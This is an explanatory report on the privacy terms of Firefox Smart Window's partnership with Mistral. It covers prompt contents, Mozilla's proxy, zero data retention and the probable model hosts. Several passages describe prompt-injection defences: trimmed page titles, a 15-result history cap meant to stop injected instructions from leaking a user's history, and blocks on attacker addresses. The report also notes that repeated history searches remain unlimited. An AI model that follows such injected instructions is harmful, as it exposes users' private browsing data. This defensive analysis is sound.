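# Privacy terms of the Mozilla and Mistral partnership for Firefox Smart Window

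## What Mozilla and Mistral announced in September 2026

Smart Window is an optional type of window in the Firefox web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Users can ask the assistant to summarize the page on screen, compare headphones open in several tabs, or list the hotels they looked at last week. Mozilla, the company that develops Firefox, belongs to a non-profit foundation and has long promoted privacy as a reason to choose its browser.

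The assistant's answers come from large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. These run on remote servers unless the user connects a model of their own. On 16 September 2026, Mozilla and Mistral AI announced that a Mistral model would join the selection of models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, co-founded the company in France in 2023. Mistral releases models with open weights, which means it publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models.

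Privacy matters more with the Smart Window assistant than with an ordinary chatbot because the assistant can use the user's open tabs and browsing history. In the sidebar, it also takes the current page as context automatically. Firefox offers ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in a sidebar too, but those chatbots cannot see open tabs or browsing history, according to *Get started with Smart Window*, Mozilla's main support article for the feature.

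### Who can use it

Mozilla introduced the idea in November 2025 as AI Window, and by August 2026 it was testing the renamed feature as a beta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant* (2026). Smart Window works only in Firefox for desktop computers, and users must turn it on, which requires a Mozilla account and acceptance of extra terms. Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026) requires users to be at least 18 and to confirm this by agreeing to the terms. Ordinary windows, which Mozilla calls classic windows, stay available, and users can block the assistant in the settings.

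The account has some bearing on privacy because Mozilla caps each user's daily chats and so presumably has to count requests per account, even though it forwards them to the model under its own IP address.

The beta opened gradually to users in the United States and Canada starting with Firefox 150, with a waitlist for early access. France followed with Firefox 155, which *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (eWEEK, 2026) dates to 1 September 2026. *Firefox 155 brings Smart Window to US, fixes Linux sleep bug* (Sneddon, 2026) listed the same three countries on release day. Smart Window therefore began opening to French users about two weeks before the companies announced the Mistral model.

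Expansion to other countries is less certain. Mistral wrote on 16 September that it expected the United Kingdom and Germany to follow later in the year. Mozilla's post that day mentioned additional European expansion in 2026 but named no country. A week later, Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) reported that Mozilla was widening the beta. News coverage from October to early December records no British or German launch, which is decent evidence that neither has happened. It is not conclusive, because Mozilla can open the beta to a new country in a routine Firefox release, as it did with France.

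### The models on offer

Mistral's post opens with the claim that Smart Window "is now powered by Mistral models". In practice Mistral supplies one option on a short menu. In May 2026, when Mozilla published Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*, the menu had three entries, each with a label for people who do not follow AI models:

- "Fast" was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gave shorter answers and produced them more quickly in Mozilla's tests.
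- "Flexible" was Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- "Personalized" was gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

More advanced users could also connect a model of their choice, an option this report calls a custom endpoint. Firefox then contacts that model without going through Mozilla's servers, and the model operator's terms apply.

In September, Mozilla added Mistral Small 4, a model with 119 billion parameters, after evaluating its performance in Smart Window, including how well it handles several languages. Rudra (2026), in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*, reported that it became the "Personalized" option, "replacing OpenAI's offering". This is relevant to privacy because in May Mozilla recommended that option to people who wanted the assistant to tailor its answers more often using memories, which are short statements about a user's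 interests that Smart Window infers from browsing and chats. If the label still means the same thing, Mistral's model is now the option for users who want the most personal answers.

Whether gpt-oss-120B is still available is harder to determine. Immediately after describing the replacement, Rudra added that "the other models are still available", and Mozilla assured users that they could still choose from "a multitude of other AI models", but neither statement mentions gpt-oss. On 25 November 2026, Mozilla's product page for Smart Window invited users to "choose from three models or bring your own". The list had three models in May, so adding Mistral without removing one would have made four. Mistral therefore probably took the place of gpt-oss, leaving Gemini and Qwen as the "other models". This is an inference from a number on a marketing page, and Mozilla reserves the right to change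 the list at any time. Users could still run gpt-oss elsewhere and connect it as a custom endpoint.

### The privacy sentence

A prompt is what Smart Window sends to a model. It contains the user's question and, where relevant, memories, text from web pages and items from the browsing history. Under Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, the assistant sends the full prompt to a Mozilla server, and Mozilla forwards it to the model. The model provider is the company that runs the model and returns the answer. It may not be the company that made the model, particularly with open-weight models. For example, another company can run Qwen, which Alibaba makes. Retention means keeping data after answering the request it was sent for.

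In a post under a joint byline, Mozilla and Mistral made their privacy promise in the third of four reasons why the partnership matters. They presented privacy as part of the product's design, and wrote that "conversations aren't saved on Mozilla's servers by default" and that "partners like Mistral agree to zero data retention".

"By default" appears to mean that the user can change the setting. In the Privacy Notice, Mozilla promises never to keep chat logs without the user's permission, and it describes one way to give permission, which is to share a chat as feedback for staff to review. Mozilla's May 2026 support article, *Is Smart Window safe and private*, similarly rules out collecting or storing conversations "for training or human review unless you opt in". The exception is therefore probably narrow. However, the article's wording suggests that chats from users who opt in might be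 used for training, whereas in the notice Mozilla rules out training models on Smart Window interactions altogether.

The qualifier applies only to the first half of the sentence. Neither company mentions a setting that would let users allow Mistral to keep anything.

The phrase "Mozilla's servers" covers less than it may seem to. It excludes the user's own computer, where Firefox automatically saves chats and anyone who shares the machine may be able to read them. It also excludes the model provider's servers, which is why the sentence needs its second half. When the assistant lacks the information to answer, Mozilla sends a query to Exa, a search company. The announcement does not make clear whether Exa counts as a partner "like Mistral". The word "conversations" also does not obviously include the browsing data that Mozilla processes to create memories, or the technical measurements that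 keep the service running.

The phrase "partners like Mistral" names only one company. Smart Window also offered models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI before September, and the sentence doesn't list which companies have agreed to which terms. Mozilla had partly addressed this in May, when it told users in its article on model choices that every model offered follows the same privacy and data-handling standards. If that still holds, switching from Mistral to Gemini should not change what the provider may keep.

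"Agree to" suggests an agreement between companies. The user is not a party to it, and the post doesn't include its text or any exceptions. "Zero data retention" is an AI industry term for a provider's contractual promise not to keep prompts or answers after it has produced the reply. The contract determines how strictly the provider must interpret "zero".

### What Mozilla and the press made of it

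Mozilla's own post of 16 September does not mention that the deal has privacy terms. In it, Mozilla argued that a handful of companies could come to control the browser, the search engine and the AI model together, and that an independent browser working with an independent AI company offers people an alternative. Mozilla also wrote about competition, switching between providers and support for French. It made no promise about retention, and the word "privacy" appears only once in the body of the post, in a quotation from Mensch.

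Press coverage shortened the promise further. K (2026), in *Mistral AI has partnered with Mozilla to bring Firefox Smart Window*, summed up the product as "private, multilingual AI". The phrase closely follows the title of Mistral's own web page, so the company did some of the shortening itself. The models that Mozilla supplies do not run on the user's computer, and their operators can read the questions, though "private" could easily suggest otherwise.

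French readers saw a more specific version in the preview text of *La startup française Mistral AI et Mozilla annoncent un nouveau partenariat*, on the technology site Developpez.com. It reports that Smart Window conversations "ne sont pas stockées sur les serveurs" ("are not stored on the servers") and breaks off mid-phrase, so any "by default" would come after the cutoff. Someone who reads only the preview doesn't learn about the exception for chats that users choose to share, or whose servers are meant. They therefore can't tell whether this is Mozilla's own practice or something its suppliers have agreed to. Rudra covered the models and languages in some detail but left out the retention terms.

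Mozilla has also been inconsistent. In an early September version of its main support article, it told users, without the qualifier "by default", that neither it nor the model providers store chat data. On the November product page, Mozilla wrote that it "doesn't keep your chat transcripts" and, shortly after, that users' chat content is "only shared when you choose". The last phrase makes sense for chats sent in as feedback, but taken literally it is wrong, because every chat question goes to Mozilla and then to a model provider.

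### Not stored, not used for training, not seen

Much of this imprecision comes from treating different promises as one. If a user has a page about a medical diagnosis open and asks the assistant to explain the treatment options, the prompt contains the question and probably much of the page.

A promise that the prompt is "not stored" means that the company should have no copy after it sends the answer, so it would have no old chats for a hacker to steal or a court to obtain. The promise does not limit who handles the text while the model is processing it.

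A promise that data is "not used for training" restricts how a company uses the data, but doesn't limit how long the company stores it. Training adjusts a model's parameters using large amounts of text, and people object to it partly because a model can later reproduce pieces of that text. A company can fully honor this promise and still store a user's medical question for months to investigate abuse or fix faults. A promise to store nothing also limits training, because a provider that really keeps no data has very little to train on later.

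Mozilla does not offer "not seen", the strongest of these assurances, for the models it supplies. Its server receives the prompt, and the provider's machines have to process the words to answer them. Mozilla offers more limited protections in the notice. Its staff do not review chat logs without consent, and the provider sees Mozilla's internet address instead of the user's. A question that includes a name or an employer may still identify the person who asked it.

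Mozilla's help pages switch between these meanings in at least two places. In the article on model choices, Mozilla answers "No" to the question of whether a user's conversation history goes to the model providers, then explains that providers do not store conversations, though they may process them briefly. The "No" is therefore about storage, although the question is about sending. In the main support article, Mozilla says of a user's chats and memories that "only you can see them" because they are on the user's device. This is true of the saved copy, at least on a computer that nobody else uses, but the same article states that chat requests travel to Mozilla's servers and on to the provider.

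### Where the terms are

To turn on Smart Window, a user agrees to the Smart Window Terms of Use and Privacy Notice, not to the announcement. These two documents supplement the four older terms and privacy notices for Firefox and Mozilla accounts. Under the Terms of Use, the Smart Window documents prevail if they conflict with the older ones. Mozilla's product page and support articles, including *Memories in Smart Window*, carry less legal weight but contain much of the detail.

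| Document | Version | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Window Privacy Notice | Text online on 23 November 2026 | What Mozilla processes, why, and on what legal basis |
| Smart Window Terms of Use | 21 April 2026 | Age limit, license, rights in questions and answers |
| Get started with Smart Window | Early September 2026 | Availability, features, summary of data handling |
| Model choices in Smart Window | May 2026 | The model menu before Mistral |
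| Is Smart Window safe and private | May 2026 | Mozilla's server as intermediary, opt-in sharing |
| Memories in Smart Window | Undated | How Firefox creates and stores memories |
| Smart Window product page | Text online on 25 November 2026 | Short privacy claims for prospective users |

In May, four months before it announced the Mistral model, Mozilla said that all models follow the same data-handling standards. The November text of the Privacy Notice refers to model companies only as third parties and partners, so its rules do not depend on which companies supply the models.

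## What leaves the computer when a user asks a question

Mozilla's Smart Window Privacy Notice gives the example question "compare the five different black sneakers I looked at last week". To answer it, Firefox has to find the five pages in the browsing history, and the model has to read them and write a comparison. The history is on the user's computer and the model is usually on a remote server, so text has to travel between the two, probably several times for a question like this.

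The notice outlines the process, and the source code Mozilla publishes for Firefox provides much of the detail. The most informative versions of the code date from March to August 2026, before Mistral's model was added to the menu, so some specifics may have changed.

### Sorting the question into chat or search

The user types into the Smart Bar, which accepts web addresses, searches and questions for the assistant. As the user types, a small model on their computer classifies the text as a chat or a search. Firefox does not offer a chat for text shorter than three characters.

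In its tests, Mozilla expects this feature to treat "tell me a joke" as a chat and "look up the best pizza in SF" as a search. The tests replace the real model with a simple check for words such as "find" and "explore", so they show how Mozilla intends to separate chats from searches but don't measure how accurately the model does it.

Text handled as a chat goes to Mozilla and then to a model provider, while text handled as a search goes to the user's search engine, whose own privacy policy applies. Under the notice, the assistant may tailor a search using memories, browsing context or earlier chats, so the search engine may learn more than the user typed.

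The sneaker question asks for a comparison of pages the user has already visited, so Firefox should treat it as a chat.

### What Firefox adds to the question

Firefox sends the question in a Mozilla prompt template that includes the browser's language, the time zone, and the current date and time. It also includes the address and title of the active tab and the addresses of any other tabs the user has selected as context.

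The template includes the address and title of the active page even when the page has nothing to do with the question. Someone who asks about sneakers in the sidebar while viewing a clinic's booking page would send the clinic's name to the model provider. The template does not include the page's text, but Mozilla instructs the model to request it if the page seems relevant.

Mozilla cuts page titles to 100 characters, mainly to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to an AI model in web content. A short title leaves less room for such instructions.

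Firefox also finds memories related to the question and inserts them before the question. For the sneaker question, a memory that the user prefers vegan products might be relevant because many shoes contain leather. If the user asks what the assistant remembers about them, the model can request every saved memory, unless the user has turned memories off for that message.

The wording of the template may have changed, because Mozilla can now edit it without releasing a new version of Firefox. *Move real time context prompts to remote settings*, by the developer bjohns, proposed moving the template out of the browser's code so that Mozilla could adjust it for each model, and Mozilla made the change in Firefox 149. However, Mozilla's March 2026 settings for the Qwen model still listed components for the date, the active tab, selected tabs and memories.

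### How the assistant searches the history

In the April 2026 code, the remote model directs the search for relevant material over several rounds. The notice could give the impression that Firefox selects this material first and then sends a single finished prompt.

Mozilla gives the model a list of tools, which are functions that Firefox can run for it. In April there were five: listing open tabs, searching the browsing history, reading pages, searching the web and retrieving memories. The model has no direct access to the browser, so it sends back a request, Firefox runs the tool on the user's computer, and the result goes to the model along with the rest of the conversation. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool.

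For the sneaker question, the exchange would probably go like this:

1. Firefox sends the question, the added context and the list of tools.
2. The model requests a history search for a phrase such as "black sneakers", with start and end dates for last week.
3. Firefox searches the history on the user's computer and sends the model up to 15 results, with their titles and addresses.
4. The model selects the five product pages and requests their text.
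5. Firefox reads the pages and sends about 10,000 characters from each.
6. The model writes the comparison.

Firefox sends the prompt off the computer three times, and the last version could contain about 50,000 characters (roughly 8,000 words) of page text. If the user asks a follow-up question in the same chat, Firefox sends the earlier conversation again but removes duplicate copies of the same page.

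This process sends more than the notice suggests. According to the notice, the request includes "only the information needed" to respond or carry out an action. But if the history search finds 15 pages and the model uses five, the titles and addresses of the other ten have still gone to Mozilla and the provider. One of them might be an article on the best black sneakers for nurses, which hints at the user's job and adds nothing to the comparison. Mozilla could reasonably reply that the model needs the full list to choose from, but the user still reveals more than the five pages they asked about.

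Mozilla explains in a code comment that without the limit of 15, a prompt injection could make the model leak the user's entire history. For that reason, the limit can't be changed in the settings, and Mozilla requires a security review before developers alter it. But the limit applies to each search, and the April code doesn't restrict the number of history searches per message as it does web searches, which are limited to one. The model could therefore try another phrase and receive another 15 results.

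According to Mozilla's main support article, Smart Window can access "history you explicitly ask about". In practice, whether it searches the history depends largely on the model. In its March instructions, Mozilla told Qwen to search the history by default when a user refers to something from "yesterday" or "last week", unless the question is clearly about open tabs. When the model requests a history search, Firefox runs it without checking whether the user asked for one. The reason given in a code comment is that the search makes no external requests. This is true of the search itself, but the results then leave the computer.

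Computers with less than 4 GB of available RAM will send less. Mozilla says parts of Smart Window need that much because they use models on the device. Without it, the assistant does not use memories to personalize answers and may be less able to search the browsing history.

### Opening pages in the background

If one of the sneaker pages is still open in a Smart Window tab, Firefox takes the text from the tab. Otherwise it loads the page again without showing it, so the shop receives another visit from the user's own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

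In April, Firefox loaded these pages with the user's credentials, so the shop could recognize a logged-in customer. The page might then include the customer's name, delivery town or recent orders. Firefox tries to remove menus and other repeated elements before it sends the text, which may remove some of these details, but not reliably all of them.

Mozilla has since made an exception for at least some pages. Its August code for web search through Exa kept a list of results for "anonymous" fetching. The name suggests that Firefox can load those pages without the user's logins. The list contains pages that Exa found, so the sneaker pages from the user's history would not be on it.

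Firefox also restricts which pages the model can open. A malicious page could instruct the model to visit an attacker's website and include the user's data in the address. Once a conversation contains both private data and text from the web, the April code blocks new addresses unless they come from open tabs, pages the user selected or results of a history search. This protects users against outsiders but doesn't reduce what Mozilla and the model provider receive.

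### Location

Under the notice, the assistant may infer the user's location when a question appears to involve a location. It would probably do so for "Which shops near me sell these sneakers?" but not for "Compare the five black sneakers."

In Mozilla's December 2026 code, Smart Window gets an approximate location from Merino, a Mozilla service, and reduces it to city, region and country. Firefox keeps this in memory and does not save it in its settings. According to Mozilla's code for the address bar, Merino finds the location by looking up the user's IP address in a database from the company MaxMind.

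The template adds the user's time zone to every question, which gives a rougher clue to their location. "Europe/Paris" reveals little about someone already using a French version of Firefox, but a North American time zone can rule out most of the continent.

### What the prompt might contain

The table below shows an invented example of the prompt after Firefox has read the five pages. In this example, the user asked the question in the sidebar while a clinic's website was open.

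| Part of the prompt | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Mozilla's rules for the assistant and the list of tools |
| Language and time | Canadian English, Toronto time zone, 3 December 2026, 19:42 |
| Active tab | The address of a clinic's booking page, titled "Book a knee surgery consultation" |
| Memories | "Prefers vegan products" and "Is training for a half marathon" |
| Question | "Compare the five black sneakers I looked at last week" |
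| History results | Titles and addresses of 12 pages, including an article called "Best black sneakers for night-shift nurses" |
| Page text | Prices, materials and reviews from five shops, one of which greets the user with "Hi Claire, deliver to Guelph?" |

The prompt contains more than the question the user typed. Mozilla promises in the notice to show which memories were added, and the user can run the question again without them. The other additions are harder to inspect. Mozilla tells Qwen in its instructions that users cannot see the raw output of the tools, and asks it to summarize that output in its answer.

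### What Smart Window cannot reach

According to Mozilla's main support article, Smart Window cannot access activity in private windows, passwords, payment information, unread emails or files on the device.

The code supports much of this list. Firefox lists only the tabs open in Smart Windows, and it does not save private browsing in the history that the assistant searches. None of the five tools in the April code can open saved passwords or payment cards. Firefox also lets the assistant read only pages with ordinary web addresses, not files opened from the user's disk.

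The protection for unread emails looks weaker. In the March instructions, Mozilla told the model that "unopened mail" was off limits, but an instruction does not technically prevent access. An inbox page usually shows the senders and subject lines of unread messages. If a user asks the assistant to summarize an open inbox, Firefox will probably send those details with the rest of the page.

The same applies to payment information. Smart Window may have no access to cards saved in Firefox, but a bank statement open in a tab is ordinary page text. The list is therefore more reliable for information Firefox stores than for information a website displays.

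Mozilla may also have to revise the list. The support article states that the assistant cannot fill out forms, but the Mozilla employee bkidane told users in *What's new in Smart Window* that the company was working on this. By December, Firefox's source code included a component that sends form-filling requests to a model, though this does not mean that Mozilla has made the feature available to users. Forms often ask for names, home addresses and phone numbers, so the feature could put more personal information into prompts.

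### The Mozilla proxy

Mozilla forwards prompts to the model provider through a proxy server. Chats with a custom endpoint bypass this server.

Mozilla calls the proxy software MLPA, short for Mozilla LLM Proxy Auth. According to its README, the introductory file for the code, the proxy checks who is making a request, applies budgets and manages individual users.

Before each chat request, Firefox obtains a token, a temporary pass that proves the user has signed in to their Mozilla account. If Firefox can't get a token, it asks the user to sign in and does not send the prompt. In the June 2026 code, the token covers both access to Smart Window and the account's user ID, so Mozilla can connect each request to an account when it arrives.

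Mozilla enforces its daily chat limits through the proxy, which keeps a budget for each user and returns an error when the user exceeds it. The same error can mean that requests are arriving too quickly or that the model provider has reached a limit of its own.

After these checks, the proxy passes the prompt to LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers use models from many companies through a single interface. This makes it fairly easy for Mozilla to add a model such as Mistral Small 4 or replace an old one. The setup instructions in the README also call for an account on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for running AI models. Vertex AI hosts other companies' models as well as Google's own, so Google may be the provider for some choices on the menu even when another company made the model.

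The proxy produces logs. In January 2026, the contributor thasan asked in *Propagate client-side flow_id to MLPA requests* for Firefox to send the proxy a "flow ID", a label that would let Mozilla match measurements from the browser with logs on its server. The June code includes a flow ID for this purpose. The logs are compatible with Mozilla's promise not to save conversations as long as they leave out the prompts and answers, but neither the request nor the README specifies what they contain.

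### What each party can see

In the table below, a company "sees" information if its computers process it, even if no employee reads it. The table covers chats that use one of Mozilla's models.

| Information | User's computer | Mozilla | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pages and memories added to the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| History that the assistant did not retrieve | Yes | Not through the chat | No |
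| Mozilla account | Yes | Yes | No |
| User's IP address | Yes | Yes | No, only Mozilla's address |
| Browser or device identifier | Yes | At least a flow ID and the account's user ID | No, according to Mozilla |
| Approximate location | Yes | Yes | Time zone, and the city if the prompt includes it |

The proxy hides the user's connection and account from the model provider, but it gives Mozilla both the account and the content. Mozilla is therefore the only company in the chain that can routinely link a question to a named account. The proxy has to read both the token and the prompt to work, so only Mozilla's promise not to keep the questions prevents the company from building a record of what each person asks.

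### Whether the model provider can identify the user

In its article on whether Smart Window is safe and private, Mozilla claims that the AI service "cannot directly identify you or your location". It lists this as a benefit of the proxy, alongside points about IP addresses and browser identifiers. The claim is mostly fair as a description of what the proxy hides, because a provider that receives only a question about sneakers has no obvious way to tell who asked it.

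Mozilla does not claim, however, that the proxy removes identifying details from the prompt. These can include what users type about themselves, the name on a page that greets a logged-in customer, and usernames, order numbers or search terms in page addresses.

In the invented example, the provider would learn that someone called Claire in or near Guelph may be a nurse who runs long distances and is considering knee surgery. That could be enough for a colleague to recognize her. Some of these inferences could be wrong. For example, Claire might have been looking at shoes for a friend.

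The claim about location is weaker, because if the assistant adds the user's city to a question about nearby shops, the provider receives it in plain text. In that case, the claim is true only in the sense that the provider can't work out the user's location from their IP address.

The provider might also be able to recognize the same person across several chats. The proxy makes this harder because all requests appear to come from Mozilla. Memories might make it easier, since the same unusual combination of interests could appear in many prompts. The code that inserts memories also puts an internal ID next to each one. A repeated ID would be strong evidence of a returning user if Firefox generates the IDs randomly, but much weaker evidence if it derives them from the text of the memory, because people with identical memories would share an ID.

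Page addresses may have become less of a privacy problem during 2026. By December, Firefox had code for replacing addresses in chats with short placeholders and turning them back into links on the user's screen. Mozilla used a similar method for web search results in August because models often make mistakes when they copy long addresses. In that case the prompt contained the full address as well as the placeholder, so the chat feature may also improve accuracy but do little for privacy.

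To link chats this way, a provider would have to keep prompts or extract information from them as they arrive. A promise to delete prompts after answering therefore reduces the risk considerably.

Users can also reduce what they send. When they start a chat from the New Tab page, Firefox leaves out the active-tab section, which would otherwise include a website's address and title. Deleting a page from the history and bookmarks keeps it out of later history searches, and users can turn off memories for a single chat. These steps do not remove a name that the user types into the question.

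## What Mistral agreed not to keep

The contract between Mozilla and Mistral is not public. Users have only the clause in the September announcement that partners like Mistral agree to zero data retention. Mistral's published general terms for business customers are the best guide to what that clause probably means, but Mozilla may have negotiated stricter or looser terms.

### What model providers usually store

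To answer a question, a provider's server loads the prompt into working memory, where the model processes it and produces the reply piece by piece. This usually takes seconds. The server can then reuse the memory for another customer's prompt.

Storage means writing the text to a disk or database, where it survives a restart and may end up in backups. Providers typically have several reasons to do this or to keep text in memory for longer:

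- Request logs help engineers trace faults. They may contain the full prompt or only the time, size and error code.
- Abuse-monitoring copies let staff look back at prompts and answers if they suspect that someone is using the model for fraud or malware.
- Cached prompts save work when the provider expects to receive the same text again, such as Mozilla's long instructions to the assistant.
- Billing records show how much text each customer sent and received. They don't need to include the text itself.

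Abuse-monitoring copies are the most sensitive of these because they contain everything. Providers commonly keep them for about a month. Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026) quotes OpenAI's default of "up to 30 days, unless longer retention is required by law".

Mistral has the same default period for its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Mistral's models. According to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*, a third-party summary of Mistral's privacy policy, the company keeps API prompts and answers for 30 days to monitor for abuse, unless the customer has activated zero data retention. Without that setting, Mistral could hold the last 30 days of Smart Window questions, page text and memories. It could also hold several overlapping copies of a single chat, because Firefox resends the conversation each time the model requests a tool.

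### What zero data retention removes

In *Zero data retention*, a guide for business customers, Mistral promises not to store or log inputs and outputs "longer than required to generate the output". The table below applies this definition to each type of record. Mistral does not address each type separately, so the last column is partly interpretation.

| Record | Usual contents | Under zero data retention |
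|---|---|---|
| Text in working memory | The prompt and the answer so far | Allowed until the answer is complete |
| Request log | Technical details, sometimes the full text | Mistral must leave out the text but can keep the details |
| Abuse-monitoring copy | The prompt and the answer | Not allowed |
| Cached prompt | Text the provider expects to receive again | Probably not allowed after the answer is complete |
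| Billing record | Customer, date and amount of text | Allowed |

Mistral could still record that Mozilla sent a prompt of about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) at 19:42 on a given day. This would reveal very little about the user, because the request comes from Mozilla and the record doesn't include what the user asked.

Mistral lists no exception in the guide for prompts that look abusive. It can presumably still screen a prompt while the model is processing it, but it can't read the prompt later. This may be why it does not offer the setting to everyone. Customers have to give a "legitimate reason", and Mistral reserves the right in *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?* to approve or deny requests at its discretion. After approval, the setting appears in the customer's administration panel, so Mozilla's staff could confirm that it is active if they use Mistral's standard service,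 but Smart Window users can't see that panel.

### Whether Smart Window fits the standard terms

Mistral offers zero data retention only for "stateless" requests, which it can answer without storing anything for later. The offer excludes services that need storage, including Agents, Conversations, file uploads and batch processing.

Smart Window's design seems to fit these limits well because Firefox keeps the chat history and runs the tools itself. In its January 2026 code, Mozilla described the messages it sends to models as "OpenAI formatted", a common format for chat completions. Mistral's zero retention covers its chat completions service, so Mozilla would not have needed special terms for an ordinary chat.

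Two of the exclusions could still matter. One is Studio Observability, a Mistral tool that stores traces of an application's activity for developers to examine later. If Mozilla's engineers sent traces containing prompts there, Mistral would store them even under zero data retention. There is no sign that Mozilla does this, and it would conflict with the public promise.

The other exclusion is for Labs and Public Preview models. Mistral Small 4 is probably neither, since Mistral released it in March 2026 and presents it alongside its other main models. But Mistral also wrote in the announcement that it was fine-tuning its models on regional languages and dialects. If Mozilla tested an early version of such a model in Smart Window, the standard zero-retention terms would not cover it.

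### Training on business customers' data

Mistral treats training separately from data retention, and customers can opt out of training without having zero data retention. According to ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs*, Mistral generally does not train on business data under its commercial terms, with five exceptions. These include Labs models, feedback that customers submit, and free or certain paid subscriptions if the customer has not opted out.

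The terms for Labs models are less clear. ConductAtlas' *Labs Models Training Opt-Out Carve-Out* reports that Mistral trains on data from these models by default, even if the customer has opted out elsewhere, and that customers must activate zero data retention separately. But Mistral's guide excludes Labs models from zero data retention. The two sources may describe different versions of the terms, or Mistral may make individual arrangements.

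The feedback exception could affect people who choose to share a Smart Window chat with Mozilla. If Mozilla forwarded the chat to Mistral as an example of a bad answer, Mistral might be able to treat it as feedback and train on it. This is speculative, and the contract may rule it out.

In the Privacy Notice, Mozilla promises that "Mozilla does not train models on your Smart Window interactions". Read literally, this covers training by Mozilla but not by Mistral or Google. For ordinary chats, zero data retention largely rules out training by those two companies as well.

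### Why Mistral's chatbot is different

Mistral's terms for its consumer chatbot, le Chat, are very different. Mistral does not offer zero data retention there on any subscription, because users expect to find their old conversations. It keeps conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account, according to ConductAtlas. Mistral then typically removes them after a short grace period.

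Mistral trains on conversations from le Chat's Free, Pro and Student plans unless the user opts out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Mistral Le Chat train on your data?*. It excludes conversations on the Team and Enterprise plans from training. If someone on the free plan asks le Chat about knee surgery, Mistral will store the question and may train on it. The provider should keep neither the question nor the answer if that person asks Mistral Small 4 in Smart Window instead.

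People who connect Mistral to Smart Window through their own API account could get weaker retention terms than those who pick Mistral from the menu. Their connection counts as a custom endpoint, so Mozilla's agreement presumably does not apply. Mistral would keep their prompts for 30 days by default, and on a free plan it might train on them.

### Who runs Mistral Small 4

Other companies could also run Small 4. Mistral released the model under the Apache 2 license, which allows commercial use, and the download is 242 GB, according to *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Willison, 2026). This is far too large for most home computers but manageable for a cloud company. NVIDIA, for example, includes the model in its API documentation (NVIDIA, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*).

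Through LiteLLM, Mozilla's proxy could also reach some Mistral models on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to LiteLLM's *Vertex AI*.

The choice of host determines whose promise matters:

- If Mistral runs the model, it receives the prompts and its agreement to keep nothing applies directly.
- If Google or another cloud company runs it, Mistral may never receive the prompts. Its promise would then be easy to keep, and users would depend on the cloud company's terms.
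- If Mozilla runs the model on rented machines, users would depend mainly on Mozilla's own promise, as well as its contract with the owner of the machines.

Mistral is the most likely host. The companies would have little reason to announce that Mistral agrees to zero data retention if Mistral never received any data. Mistral also sells access to Small 4 through its own API. But this evidence is indirect, and neither the announcement nor the Privacy Notice identifies the host.

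The announcement names no country and contains no commitment about where the data goes. French users might assume that a French company processes their questions in France, particularly since the announcement promotes "sovereign AI", but a company can rent servers abroad.

The agreement may have needed to take effect before the companies announced it. Mozilla scheduled the help text about Mistral to appear with Firefox 155 on 1 September, according to its support team's task *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155*. A contributor had already translated the text into French by 10 August. If Mozilla offered the model as soon as that version came out, Mistral was receiving prompts about two weeks before the announcement.

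### Who runs Gemini and Qwen

Google does not release the weights of its Gemini models, so it almost certainly runs the Gemini option itself. Mozilla planned to replace Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with version 3.1 around the release of Firefox 152, according to Mozilla's *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article*. This would have changed the model but not the company that receives the prompts.

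Qwen's host is harder to identify. When OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tested an early version of Smart Window in March, the reporter asked each model where it was running. Gemini's reply didn't address the question, Qwen's named Alibaba Cloud, and gpt-oss's named OpenAI's servers. The reporter doubted the replies were reliable but thought they fit with Mozilla being unable to afford to run such large models itself.

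These answers are weak evidence because a language model has no built-in way to find out whose computer it is running on, and it can easily guess the name of the company that made it. In its March instructions, Mozilla told Qwen to say it was powered by Qwen, but did not tell it who hosted the model.

In January, Mozilla listed the default model in Firefox's code as "qwen3-235b-a22b-instruct-2507-maas". Google Cloud's *Qwen3 235B* gives the same ID for a version of the model that Google runs for its customers. The ending "maas" stands for "model as a service". The matching IDs and the Vertex AI account in the proxy's instructions make it very likely that Google ran Qwen for Smart Window in early 2026.

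Questions that people asked Qwen therefore probably went to Google rather than Alibaba. People who avoided Qwen because of Alibaba probably had no need to, and those who chose it to avoid Google probably sent Google their questions anyway. Google Cloud lists the United States as the processing location for this model, so prompts from Canadian users probably crossed the border.

Google's arrangement seems to have ended since then. Google Cloud lists this version of Qwen among the models it is withdrawing, with the dates 21 July and 21 October 2026, and suggests that customers deploy the model themselves. The dates are probably when Google announced the withdrawal and when it shut the service down. If so, Mozilla had to run Qwen on rented machines, find another provider or replace the model by late October. Its product page still offered three models in November, but that doesn't show which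 option Mozilla chose.

| Model | Maker | Probable host | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | Mistral | Moderate: the announcement's promise makes most sense this way |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Google | Google | Strong: Google does not release the weights |
| Qwen3-235B in early 2026 | Alibaba | Google, in the United States | Strong: identical model ID and a Vertex AI account |
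| Qwen3-235B after 21 October 2026 | Alibaba | Unknown | Google appears to have withdrawn its version |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Unknown | Weak: the ID in Firefox has no "maas" ending |

The gpt-oss entry is uncertain because Mozilla's proxy can also reach that model through Google. A proxy's operator can rename models, so the missing ending doesn't rule Google out.

### Whether every model follows the same standards

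In its May article on model choices, Mozilla answered "No" to the question of whether different models handle data differently. This is plausible for retention, because Mozilla chooses the suppliers and can refuse to offer a model whose host won't accept its terms. Getting the same retention terms for all three models was probably also easier than the menu suggests. If Google ran both Gemini and Qwen, one customer agreement might have covered both, although Google could still apply different settings to each.

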